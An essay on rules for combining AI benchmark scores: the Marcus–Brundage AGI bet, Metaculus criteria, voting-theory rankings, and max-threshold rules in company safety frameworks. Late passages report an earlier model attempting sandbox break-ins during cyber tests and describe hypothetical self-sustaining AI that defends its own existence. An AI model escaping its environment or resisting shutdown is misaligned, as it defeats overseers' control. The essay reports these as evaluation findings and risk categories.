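| Make scientific discoveries | Paradigm-shifting, at Nobel standard |
| Turn written proofs into machine-checkable form | Success on 20 papers out of 20 |

Marcus and Brundage say that four of the tasks suit ordinary adults, two need experts, and four stretch the most proficient people, apparently in the order of the list. The pass mark is eight out of ten, so a system that does all six of the easier tasks still needs two of the last four. The proof task has a conjunctive rule of its own, because all 20 conversions must be correct. A system that converts each paper correctly 95% of the time would get all 20 right only 36% of the time, and it would need about 96.6% accuracy per paper for an even chance.

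In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on 3 September 2026, Marcus wrote that as far as he knew no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks. He has staked money and his reputation on that side of the bet, but a mutually agreed panel of judges will decide it. The evidence differs a good deal from task to task.

Models can now take in whole films and novels, and a novel of 100,000 words fits easily into a context window of a million tokens. But nobody seems to have shown that a model can handle new works as reliably as the bet requires, without inventing details. Invented details are also the problem with the obituaries and legal briefs, because one made-up fact or case ruins an otherwise excellent piece. Search tools help with both, but the briefs look easier because a program can check whether a cited case exists.

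Video games are probably the domain closest to a pass. ARC Prize reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. But the games in that benchmark are small puzzle worlds, and the bet covers almost any new game, so a panel would want results on longer commercial games.

The coding task has no comparable demonstration. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was far longer than 10,000 lines, but the Lean checker could reject any wrong step. A non-expert who describes an app in plain words has no such checker, and much of the difficulty is working out what the person meant.

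No AI system has produced an acknowledged Pulitzer-level book or Oscar-level screenplay. Judges would have to rely on taste, and "little or no human involvement" is hard to verify once an editor has changed the text.

Discovery has moved fastest. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from the then unreleased Astra, on problems that by its account had seen no substantial progress for at least ten years. The Insider's *OpenAI отчиталась о десяти математических прорывах новой модели Astra* notes that OpenAI supplied versions of all ten proofs that can be checked in Lean, which detects logical errors but not whether a result is new or important. Marcus, in *Two critical updates re*, objected that OpenAI had not said how many problems the model had tried and failed to solve, which left "a numerator without a denominator". He added that Levent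 Alpöge had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours using a model already on sale, and that the mathematician Terence Tao distinguishes solving open problems from building theory.

Alpöge's own proof arrived three months later. A proof of the Riemann Hypothesis is the strongest candidate so far for the ninth task, but a panel could still reject it, arguing that a mathematician directed the work or that settling a conjecture doesn't shift a paradigm. Such judgments are hard to settle even for people who set the criterion themselves. In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster revisits a January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. The forecaster first decided that the prediction had clearly failed, then found the matter more ambiguous on a closer look.

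The same results are relevant to the last task, converting proofs, but OpenAI chose which proofs to formalise, and the bet requires 20 papers from different areas. It is also unclear which system should get the credit under the bet. The AGI Society points out that an internal model stronger than Astra produced OpenAI's proposed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, and that Astra formalised and checked it. Marcus and Brundage forbid ten completely separate systems but allow some tailoring to each task, using around a million dollars of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

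Forecasters expected from the start that AI would eventually do the tasks, but late. An early copy of the Metaculus forecasting question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* shows 54 forecasters giving Marcus an 83% chance. Related questions with a 2030 deadline stood at 99% for reading a novel and reliably answering questions about it, and 90% for converting proofs. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Marcus expected no single system to solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025.

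*AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, from the research and advisory firm Forrester, objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI. The list would be absurd as a definition, since a person would have to write sound briefs and flawless software and also, for example, win a Pulitzer and a Nobel to count as generally intelligent. But Marcus and Brundage call eight passes "strong evidence" of generality, and the bar for strong evidence can be set as high as one likes. A system that fails may still be as general as any human, which people overlook when they cite the bet as though it defined AGI.

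### The Metaculus questions

Metaculus needs criteria that an administrator can apply on a particular day, and its two best-known AGI questions use conjunctive rules with four parts each. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly* asks for one unified system that can do all of the following:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with it and try to expose it as a machine;
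- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, from human-readable instructions;
- answer at least 75% of questions correctly in every subject of a large question set that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues assembled, and 90% on average;
- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS at the first attempt.

"Unified" means that the system must, for instance, be able to explain its answers or report its progress while it builds the car. An assistant that calls AlphaFold and a robot controller without understanding either would not qualify.

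The question set requires both an average and a minimum score, much as Dutch schools do. Leading models passed 90% on average in 2024. The 75% minimum in each subject is harder to judge because some of the questions contain errors. Aryo Gema and colleagues, in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), checked a sample and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that knows virology perfectly could score below 75% because the answer key is wrong, and it would then fail the whole requirement. People score far lower than leading models. The paper that introduced the set reported 34.5% for crowd workers without special training. *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?* describes the four tasks as ones that at least some humans can complete, which may be true only of each task separately.

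Models now tackle much harder coding problems than those in APPS, and developers seem to have stopped reporting the benchmark, so the coding requirement is probably within reach but unconfirmed. The Turing test requirement remains unmet. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) found that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, but in five-minute text conversations, far short of the required two hours with a judge who can send pictures and sound.

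Assembling the car is the furthest off. *Alan's conservative countdown to AGI*, which puts progress towards AGI at 98%, reports that Google DeepMind's robot model of July 2026 unscrewed a light bulb in 92% of attempts, screwed one in 36% of the time and sealed a ziplock bag 40% of the time. Errors compound over a long assembly. If a kit took 100 steps and a robot managed each 92% of the time without being able to recover from a mistake, it would finish about one car in 4,000. At 99% a step it would finish more than one in three, which would be enough because Metaculus accepts a single demonstration.

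The second question, on "weakly general" AI, drops the robot requirement. The system must pass a Turing test at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize, score at least 90% on common-sense questions where humans also score 90%, reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college admissions exam) from images of the pages, and explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge within the equivalent of 100 hours of play. Current models comfortably meet the SAT and common-sense requirements. The Loebner contest no longer runs, so an administrator would have to accept a substitute.

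Montezuma's Revenge is an odd requirement for weakly general AI. The limit of a hundred hours of play is about 22 million frames at 60 frames a second, while Agent57 trained on up to 90 billion, roughly 4,000 times as many. Limiting practice is in the spirit of Chollet's definition of intelligence. But no developer has much reason to run a leading model on a 1984 video game under exactly these conditions, and a rule that requires a pass on every test can't be met until someone does.

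## Counting wins test by test

Counting wins depends only on which system did better on each test, so a tester doesn't have to justify a pass mark for every domain. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* illustrates the idea with a pentathlon of archery, basketball, cycling, synchronised swimming and tennis. Adding baskets to seconds makes no sense, but competitors can be ranked in every event. A tester can treat each ranking as a ballot, with the tests as voters and the systems as candidates, and then apply a rule from voting theory.

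The three invented systems finish in these orders:

| Domain | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | Specialist | Uneven system | Even assistant |
| Writing | Uneven system | Even assistant | Specialist |
| Mathematics | Uneven system | Even assistant | Specialist |
| Operating a computer | Uneven system | Even assistant | Specialist |
| Remembering across sessions | Even assistant | Uneven system | Specialist |

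Rescaling the scores has no effect on these ballots as long as higher scores stay higher.

### Majorities, points and priorities

*Pairwise majority* compares two systems at a time and ranks the one that wins more tests higher. The uneven system beats both the even assistant and the specialist by 4 tests to 1, and the even assistant beats the specialist by 4 to 1, so the uneven system ranks first, the even assistant second and the specialist last. A system that beats every other is a *Condorcet winner*, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed such votes in 1785.

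The *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda proposed a few years earlier, awards points for each system's place on each test. With three systems, first place earns two points, second place one and last place none. The uneven system gets 8 points, the even assistant 5 and the specialist 2. Averaging the finishing places produces the same order, as does the mean win rate, which HELM, a large suite of language model tests, uses for its rankings.

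Under a *lexicographic* rule, the tester lists the domains by importance and compares systems on the top one. The next domain matters only if they tie. If memory is at the top, the even assistant ranks first, the uneven system second and the specialist third. If protein structure is at the top, the specialist ranks first and the even assistant last. Exact ties are rare, so the domains further down seldom matter. With memory at the top, an uneven system that scored 39 in memory would rank below an even assistant that scored 40, even if the uneven system scored 1,000 in mathematics. Coarser scores give the other domains more influence. If the tester records only whether a system has some memory or none, the assistant and the uneven system tie, and the next domain on the list puts the uneven system ahead.

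Testers can also give domains different weights in a majority vote. The specialist then comes first if protein structure carries more than half the weight, and the even assistant comes first if memory does. Otherwise the uneven system wins, apart from ties at exactly half. A majority vote limits the value of a peak much more than the uncapped average, under which a weight of only 17.5% on protein structure was enough for the specialist to beat the uneven system. A tester could still rig the result by splitting protein structure into five rows, which would put the specialist first by 5 to 4 over each rival.

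### A majority with a veto

A critic of amnesiac systems may accept most of this and still object that a 4 to 1 win should not count when the one loss is a disaster. *Outranking* methods, a branch of decision analysis, combine a majority with a veto. Bernard Roy and his colleagues at the French consultancy SEMA developed the best-known family, ELECTRE, in the 1960s, after weighted sums had given them trouble in advising firms on new activities. In the simplest version, system A outranks system B if it meets two conditions:

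- **Concordance.** The domains in which A scores at least as high as B carry at least a set share of the total weight, such as 70%.
- **No veto.** B does not lead A in any domain by more than that domain's veto threshold.

With equal weights and no vetoes, the invented systems rank as they do under pairwise majority. Suppose the tester adds a veto threshold of 25 points for memory. The even assistant leads the uneven system by 30 points on memory, so the uneven system no longer outranks it. The assistant doesn't outrank the uneven system either, because it leads in only one domain of five. Both still outrank the specialist, so the result is a shortlist of two with no winner. This is normal for the method. The decision analyst Denis Bouyssou notes that outranking relations can leave pairs unranked, and that A may outrank B and B outrank C without A outranking C.

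Unlike a pass mark, a veto depends on the rival's score. If the assistant's memory score fell from 40 to 30, the gap would shrink to 20 points and the uneven system would outrank the assistant again, even though its own memory score had not changed.

Vetoes can also help the specialist. With a threshold of 100 points for protein structure, neither rival outranks the specialist, because it leads them by 400 and 460 points there, and it is no longer last. If every domain had a threshold of 25 points, no system would outrank any other, as in the dominance test. Setting the thresholds again requires judging what a point is worth in each domain, at least for large gaps. Many outranking methods require this for small gaps too, because they treat a lead below a second threshold as a tie.

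### Arrow's theorem for benchmarks

Pairwise majority, the Borda count and the lexicographic rule each have a characteristic fault, and the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some fault is unavoidable. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, restate his theorem with tests as voters and models as candidates. With at least three models and three tests, no rule that uses only the finishing orders can do all of the following:

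- turn every possible set of ballots into a consistent ranking;
- put A above B whenever A beats B on every test;
- prevent any single test from settling every comparison on its own;
- rank A against B using only how each test orders those two, whatever other models are on the list.

The lexicographic rule fails the third requirement, since the top test decides. Pairwise majority fails the first, and the Borda count fails the last. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tests, in which a fourth model, D, joins the first three:

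| Number of tests | Order of A, B and C | Order after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

Among the first three models, A beats B by 6 tests to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Majority voting therefore produces a cycle in which each model loses to another. Under the Borda count, A and B tie at 10 points, and C has 7. When D is added, B has 19 points and A has 16, although A's and B's test results are unchanged and D loses to B on every test.

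Adding a weak model can also reverse the order of two stronger ones. Suppose A beats B on three tests out of five, so it leads by 3 Borda points to 2. If model C then enters, and finishes last on those three tests and between B and A on the other two, B has 7 points, A has 6 and C has 2. The same can happen to the invented systems if someone enters four note-taking programs that score 20 on memory and 0 on everything else. All four finish between the even assistant and the uneven system on memory, so the assistant overtakes the uneven system by 25 points to 24. A company could exploit this by submitting several near-copies of one product.

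Arrow's theorem doesn't cover rules that use the size of the scores. If the scores are fixed, adding a model never changes which of two others has the higher average. *Absolute Ranking* (2024), a paper on testing optimisation algorithms, argues that testers can avoid the problem because, unlike election officials, they have the raw measurements. Testers then have to put those measurements on a common scale.

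### How often the faults appear

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for both faults in HELM's results for 23 language models on 57 exam subjects. They used measures of performance as the voters, rather than subjects. These are the results for three models in formal logic, where a higher accuracy is better and a lower time or length is better:

| Measure | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
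|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.65 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Time (seconds) | 0.49 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Length of answer (bytes) | 1.17 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of measures and found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. They also found 44 subjects in which adding one model reversed the Borda order of two others. In world history, adding Llama 2 moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, although Llama 2 was less accurate than all 15 models already on the list.

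By these counts, a determined search usually finds a problem, but the typical case is much better. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subjects, models and measures, majority voting gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random ballots. It never produced a cycle with three measures of accuracy, but with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency, the ranking was consistent 81% of the time. Cycles therefore seem to come mostly from tests that reward conflicting qualities.

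Gordienko and colleagues also describe conditions that rule out cycles. One comes from a 1948 result by Duncan Black. If the models can be arranged in a line so that each test's ranking has a single peak and falls away on either side of it, an odd number of equally weighted tests always gives a consistent majority ranking. The three invented systems meet this condition with the uneven system in the middle, because it never finishes last. When the majority ranking isn't consistent, a tester can still look for a Condorcet winner, which beats every other model, or a shortlist whose members all beat everything outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, an online collection of machine learning results, 40 gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a Condorcet winner. Eighteen of the remaining 19 yielded a shortlist.

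Zhang and Hardt compared 18 benchmarks and found that the more differently a benchmark's tests ranked the models, the more its overall ranking moved after irrelevant changes. Tests of protein structure and office work would rank models very differently, so a benchmark that included both would probably have a fragile ranking.

### What happened when researchers re-ranked models

Several groups have applied voting rules to published results, with mixed effects on who came first:

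| Results re-ranked | Comparison | Change of winner |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME (language tasks) | Borda count against the average | None |
| Nine sets of generated texts, example by example | Average against two versions of the Borda count | Three different winners in eight of nine |
| GLUE | Eight voting rules against averages | Two rules |
| SuperGLUE | The same | Seven rules |
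| VALUE (video and language tasks) | The same | Three rules |
| 54 Atari games, eight agents | Nine voting rules against each other | None |
| AgentBench (eight practical tasks), 25 language models | The same | None |

The first two rows come from Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?* They wanted the Kemeny ranking, the order that contradicts the ballots on the fewest pairs of systems, and used the Borda count as an approximation because the exact ranking is hard to compute. The same systems won the three language benchmarks under both rules, but lower places changed, and the system ranked third on XTREME by average came sixth. The rules disagreed much more when each example in a dataset was a ballot. According to *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026), the Borda count gives the same ranking as accuracy if every model gets one attempt at each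 question and is marked right or wrong, since every win is then the same size.

*Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) re-ranked the GLUE, SuperGLUE and VALUE leaderboards, which include human scores. The seven changes on SuperGLUE appear to include ties and one rule that produced no winner, because no system beat all the others. On GLUE, the human baseline rose 13 places to second under a rule that counts only first places, because people were best at several of the tasks. On SuperGLUE, people came first under three of the rules. Whether machines had overtaken people at these language tasks therefore depended partly on how the results were combined.

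Adding a person to the list also lets us use counting rules to judge whether a system is AGI. A competent human, who scores 100 in every domain by definition, beats the even assistant 5 to 0 and the specialist 4 to 1. Against the uneven system, the person wins at operating a computer and at memory, loses at writing and mathematics, and ties on protein structure, so the two are equal under a majority vote. A critic who finds that absurd would want a veto on memory, so that the system's loss there would be enough to block the result.

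The last two rows of the table come from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. An agent called Rainbow won on Atari under all nine voting rules, and GPT-4 did the same on AgentBench. Another Atari agent, A3C, came second when only first places counted but fifth under the Borda count, because it was the best on many games but poor on others. Changing the voting rule tends to affect the rank of a system with uneven results more than that of a strong all-round leader.

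The same paper tested which rules predict results best, using records of more than 31,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player board game. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by their majority wins minus their majority defeats, predicted the finishing orders of new games better than Elo, the rating system used in chess. The Borda count did worse than Elo. Predictive accuracy is a fair way to choose a rule when there are future games to predict, but there is no agreed outcome to predict for general capability.

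People can also be the voters, as on LMArena, a popular leaderboard that ranks language models by users' choices between pairs of answers. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) argues that users' tastes may differ too much for a single measure of quality to explain their choices. In its example, users try only the top three models, and 40% dislike all three. Moving a model that this minority likes into the top three would serve them better, even if a majority prefers other models.

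### A narrow win and a thousandfold win

Counting wins avoids the need for a common scale by ignoring the size of every lead. *Absolute Ranking* points out that neighbours in a ranking are one place apart, however large the gap between their raw scores. If the invented specialist's protein score fell from 500 to 101, or rose to 500,000, every ballot would stay the same.

Counting wins also hides most of what AlphaFold achieved at CASP14. Its typical backbone error was about a third of the next best method's, but it would have earned the same credit if that method had been only 1% worse. In a list of five domains, the breakthrough counts as one win, the same as the even assistant gets for remembering slightly more than the uneven system.

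Small differences can also count for too much. If two systems are equally good at a task, random error in the test will usually put one ahead and give it a full win. Testers can limit this by repeating the test or by counting gaps within the margin of error as ties. Neither method helps a specialist with an enormous lead, which still has to win tests carrying more than half the total weight to beat the even assistant.

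## Ranking by the single highest score

Unlike a count of wins, the *maximum rule* gives the specialist full credit for its lead in protein structure, because it scores each system by its best domain alone:

S = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

A power mean approaches the highest score as its exponent grows without limit. Under this rule the specialist's four zeros don't affect its score, and it ranks first with 500. The uneven system ranks second with 150 for mathematics, and the even assistant ranks last with 40.

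Ranking by the highest score requires no weights, and like the lowest score, the highest score stays the same if a tester lists algebra three times. But the rule compares scores from different subjects directly, so the tester has to believe that 500 in protein structure and 150 in mathematics are on the same scale. If the tester scores protein structure against laboratory measurements instead of a competent human, the specialist's score falls to 100 and the uneven system ranks first. If the tester caps scores at 100, the two systems tie.

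Ranking by the single highest score works poorly as a measure of general ability. A pocket calculator does arithmetic far faster than any person, so a ranking that includes arithmetic speed could put it above everyone. The method makes more sense for judging how much harm a system could do, since one very strong ability may be enough to cause it. AI companies use a version of this method in their safety policies.

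### A separate line for each danger

A company's safety framework lists dangerous abilities and sets a threshold for each one. If cᵢ is the threshold in dangerous domain i, the company has to act when

max(x₁/c₁, x₂/c₂, …, xₙ/cₙ) ≥ 1

This is a disjunctive rule, since crossing any one threshold is enough. Dividing by the threshold also removes the need for a common scale, because 1 in every domain now means the level at which the company expects serious harm. The result depends heavily on which domains are listed. If protein structure is not on the list, the specialist's 500 crosses no threshold. If operating a computer is the only domain listed, with a threshold of 50, the uneven system crosses it with 60 and the other two do not.

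*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes two ways a model can reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The model can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal.

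On 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at this level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. Because some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones, and Astra again did far better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. The designation did not depend on Astra's writing, its long-term memory, or whether it is AGI.

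In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level. Without waiting to be sure, it delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. It then planned to release the model with its most advanced cybersecurity functions limited at first to a small group of testers.

Anthropic also treats each danger separately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a table with four rows:

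| Danger | When a model reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | It can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | It can stand in for the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | It is moderately able to act on its own and deceive, people rely on it heavily, and it has wide access to sensitive assets |
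| Automated research | It can replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed for reasons probably linked to automation |

Anthropic calls the first two thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, though with some uncertainty about CB-2. Three weeks later it reached the same verdict on Claude Opus 5.5.

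### A limited remedy

A company need not withhold a whole system because it scores high in one domain. Anthropic releases the same model weights as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for people and organisations it has vetted. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos relaxes some of them. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic sends most cybersecurity tasks given to Opus 5.5 to an older model, Opus 4.8.

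These measures change which capabilities the public can use. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, so they tie in a ranking of underlying ability, but Fable ranks lower in the restricted fields if the ranking is based on what an ordinary customer can get.

OpenAI describes two dangers. The first is a malicious user, whom a company can stop by refusing dangerous requests. The second is a model that uses its skill without permission while doing something else, possibly inside the company before release. Restricting one field works less well against the second danger, so OpenAI monitors Astra's reasoning and actions more widely. It warns that its checks may interrupt tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

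### Dangerous before general

*A Definition of AGI* names several kinds of AI that could matter strategically and might arrive before or after AGI. Three of them are:

- **Pandemic AI**, which can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.
- **Cyberwarfare AI**, which can plan and carry out complex, multi-stage attacks on critical infrastructure such as energy grids.
- **Self-sustaining AI**, which can run indefinitely without help, acquire resources and defend its own existence.

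Any of these kinds of AI could have a low AGI score. A pandemic AI might know little history and have no musical judgment, but those gaps would not make it safer. Cyberwarfare AI is close to OpenAI's Critical level, though the definitions differ. The Astra designation doesn't establish that Astra could disable an energy grid.

Morris and colleagues add that the order in which a system acquires its skills may affect safety, for example if it becomes strong in chemical engineering before it becomes strong in ethical reasoning. None of the rules discussed so far can reflect this concern, because none lowers a system's score when one of its abilities improves. Suppose two systems have the same abilities, including in chemistry, except that one reasons better about ethics. That system ranks at least as high as the other under any of these rules, yet it may well be less dangerous. A ranking by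 danger has to let some abilities count against others, or measure separately how a system tends to behave.

OpenAI measured behaviour separately by giving models very hard cybersecurity tasks in a simulated environment, where they could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, although Astra was the more capable attacker. These are the company's own tests under artificial conditions, so they are limited evidence about real use, but they do show that a more capable attacker can attempt such break-ins less often.

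Morris and colleagues add that abilities are only a precondition for risk, which also depends on the interface, the task and the user. They expect the risks from narrow systems to come mostly from how people use them. AlphaFold's Level 5 rating for skill therefore does not show how dangerous it is.

### When a peak overstates the danger

Many harmful projects need several abilities, such as knowledge, planning and persistence. Based on Kremer's model of production, we can estimate a system's chance of completing such a project by multiplying its chances of success at each step. The table does this for three more invented systems (an adviser, an agent and an office assistant) and a harmful project with three independent steps. In each of seven unrelated domains, the adviser and the agent score zero and the office assistant scores 50%.

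| System | Knowledge | Planning | Persistence | Highest score | Average of ten domains | Success alone | Success with a capable partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% | 11% | 0.9% | 73% |
| Agent | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 18% | 22% | 49% |
| Office assistant | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 13% | 41% |

If the systems work alone, the agent is the most dangerous and the adviser is nearly harmless. But the maximum rule ranks the adviser first, and the average ranks the office assistant first because the seven unrelated domains raise its score.

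In the last column, each system has a human partner who scores 90% on planning and persistence but lacks the knowledge. The ranking then matches the maximum rule's, because the partner makes up for the adviser's weaknesses. A partner who had the knowledge but no persistence would succeed only 8% of the time with the adviser and 49% with the agent. A peak is therefore most dangerous when it supplies what a malicious person lacks, and the maximum rule can't account for that unless the tester specifies who will use the system.

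The companies' thresholds specify how much human help a model has. OpenAI's Critical level concerns attacks carried out without people, so a model needs every ability the attack requires. Anthropic's two weapons thresholds assume that people are involved. For known weapons, those people have basic technical training, and for novel weapons, they are a well-funded team that lacks only the knowledge of a few hundred leading specialists.

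Within a single danger, a company may use a much stricter rule than the maximum. Anthropic's framework takes the maximum over dangers, but its threshold for novel weapons requires that a team with the model could complete the whole project from start to finish. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 explains that the model did not improve on several weaknesses the company had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1, and that these limit its ability to replace scarce experts. Opus 5.5 had strong results on individual tests, but they were not enough to meet the threshold.

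By contrast, a system without any peak might cross the misalignment threshold. If a score of 40 counts as moderate, the hypothetical assistant with even scores could cross it once a company relied on it heavily and gave it access to important systems. The maximum rule ranks that assistant last, so it would understate this danger. Capability profiles also leave out access and reliance.

### When an average hides it

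An overall score can miss a difference that matters for safety. Thezvi's *Claude Opus 5* reports that Anthropic's own composite index of capability gave Opus 5 a score of 162.1 and Fable 5 a score of 161, which makes them practically level. But Opus 5 was weaker at attacking computer systems, and it could not chain many attacks together as Mythos 5, a less restricted version of Fable 5, could. Anthropic had deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on such tasks. Its filters for blocking risky requests could therefore be looser, and they triggered 85% less often than Fable 5's.

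Thezvi predicted that this approach would help only temporarily. In September Opus 5.5 matched Mythos 5.1 in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic gave it the same protections as Fable 5.1, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5.5, Its Most Powerful Model Yet*. The overall index would not have justified treating Opus 5 and Fable 5 differently in July, and might have risen only modestly when Opus 5.5 needed tighter controls.

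### Tests that run out at the top

A ranking by peaks depends on accurate scores at the top of the scale, where tests are often least informative. Once Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, the test could not measure further gains. Anthropic had a similar problem when it ran a simulated influence campaign with a version of Mythos 5.1 that lacked the usual safety training. The score fell in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have reached its ceiling and its targets were simulated people.

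Experts can assess a model when automatic tests are no longer enough, but their judgments take longer and are harder for outsiders to check. MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence behind the CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, pointed out that the decision depended on evaluations that need a lot of human work. The newest automatic test for that threshold known to the reviewers dated from May 2026.

Random error pushes the highest score up, just as it pushes the lowest score down. With an error of 5 points in each test, the even assistant's highest score would average about 46 over five domains instead of 40, and about 53 over a hundred. A company that adds more dangers to its list will therefore raise more false alarms unless it repeats the tests whose scores come close to a threshold.

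### Decisions that a peak can settle

False alarms also do harm. OpenAI accepts that its protections for Astra can slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems, and Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's filters will block some harmless requests. Whether such safeguards are worthwhile depends on how much harm they might prevent. Suppose they would fully prevent a disaster 1,000 times as harmful as restricting a harmless model. Restricting the model then leads to less expected harm whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 1 in 1,001, or about 0.1%. With stakes like these, it makes sense for a company to restrict a model when it cannot rule out a dangerous ability. If the disaster were only three times as harmful as the restriction, the chance would have to exceed 25%.

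A ranking by peaks in dangerous domains suits decisions about who may use a function, how securely to store a model, and which abilities to test again before release. It also suits forecasts of when a particular danger will arrive, since the danger could arrive years before AGI. It does little to help someone choose a system for one job, because the relevant score is the one in that job's domain, even if another system has a higher peak elsewhere.

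## Weighting domains by economic value

Someone filling a single job needs only the score for that job. An employer with hundreds of different jobs has to combine the scores, and can weight each one by how much it pays for that work. If a company spends ten times as much on writing as on mathematics, it can give writing ten times the weight. *A Definition of AGI* instead weights all its domains equally.

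The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's April 2018 charter, relies on economic value. It describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That month, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the charter as a plan to make machines smarter than people.

The definition has four parts. "Highly autonomous" excludes a system that does well only while a person supplies context and corrects mistakes, though the charter does not specify how much autonomy is required. "Outperform humans" means that a system passes in a kind of work by doing it even slightly better than humans. The definition does not specify whether those humans are typical workers or the best ones, or whether a system outperforms them if it does equally good work at a hundredth of the price. "Most" presumably means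 more than half. "Economically valuable" determines which domains count and how much weight each one gets.

Read this way, the charter uses a weighted counting rule, much like the one Alkire and Foster designed for measuring poverty. A system gets a domain's full weight if it outperforms people there, and none of it if it falls even slightly short. A system ten times better than people at mathematics therefore gets no more credit in that domain than one that is slightly better.

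### Most of what?

"Most" could refer to tasks, jobs, hours or wages. Suppose an invented economy has 100 workers who all work the same hours, and an AI system beats people at some of their tasks:

| Occupation | Workers | Pay per hour | Tasks at which the system wins | Share of hours those tasks take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 50 | $20 | 1 of 4 | 10% |
| Clerks | 30 | $25 | 6 of 6 | 100% |
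| Lawyers | 20 | $100 | 7 of 10 | 60% |

The same system is AGI on two readings and falls short on the other two:

| What "most" counts | The system's share | More than half? |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 70% | Yes |
| Whole jobs | 30% | No |
| Hours | 47% | No |
| Wages | 55% | Yes |

Counting whole jobs is the strictest reading, because one task the system can't do is enough to exclude the job. Counting tasks is the easiest to manipulate, since an analyst can divide a lawyer's work into ten tasks or thirty. "Economically valuable" suggests weighting by wages, but then a change in pay can change the result even if the technology stays the same. If care workers' pay rose from $20 to $29 an hour, the system's share of wages would fall just below half.

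### The three systems under economic weights

Two testers who both want to weight by value can also disagree about which ability earned the money. One might credit each hour's pay to the ability the worker is visibly using. Another might credit it to the ability without which the work would fail, and decide that over half of all pay depends on remembering what happened in earlier weeks. Their weights, which are invented, could look like this:

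| Domain | Weight by visible activity | Weight by dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Protein structure | 1% | 1% |
| Writing | 35% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 5% | 4% |
| Operating a computer | 44% | 30% |
| Remembering across sessions | 15% | 55% |

The table below shows the three systems' results with scores capped at 100. The last two rows include only the work at which a system beats people, following the charter's rule.

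| Measure | Specialist | Even assistant | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average, visible activity | 1 | 40 | 68.9 |
| Weighted average, dependence | 1 | 40 | 38.5 |
| Value at which it beats people, visible activity | 1% | 0% | 40% |
| Value at which it beats people, dependence | 1% | 0% | 14% |

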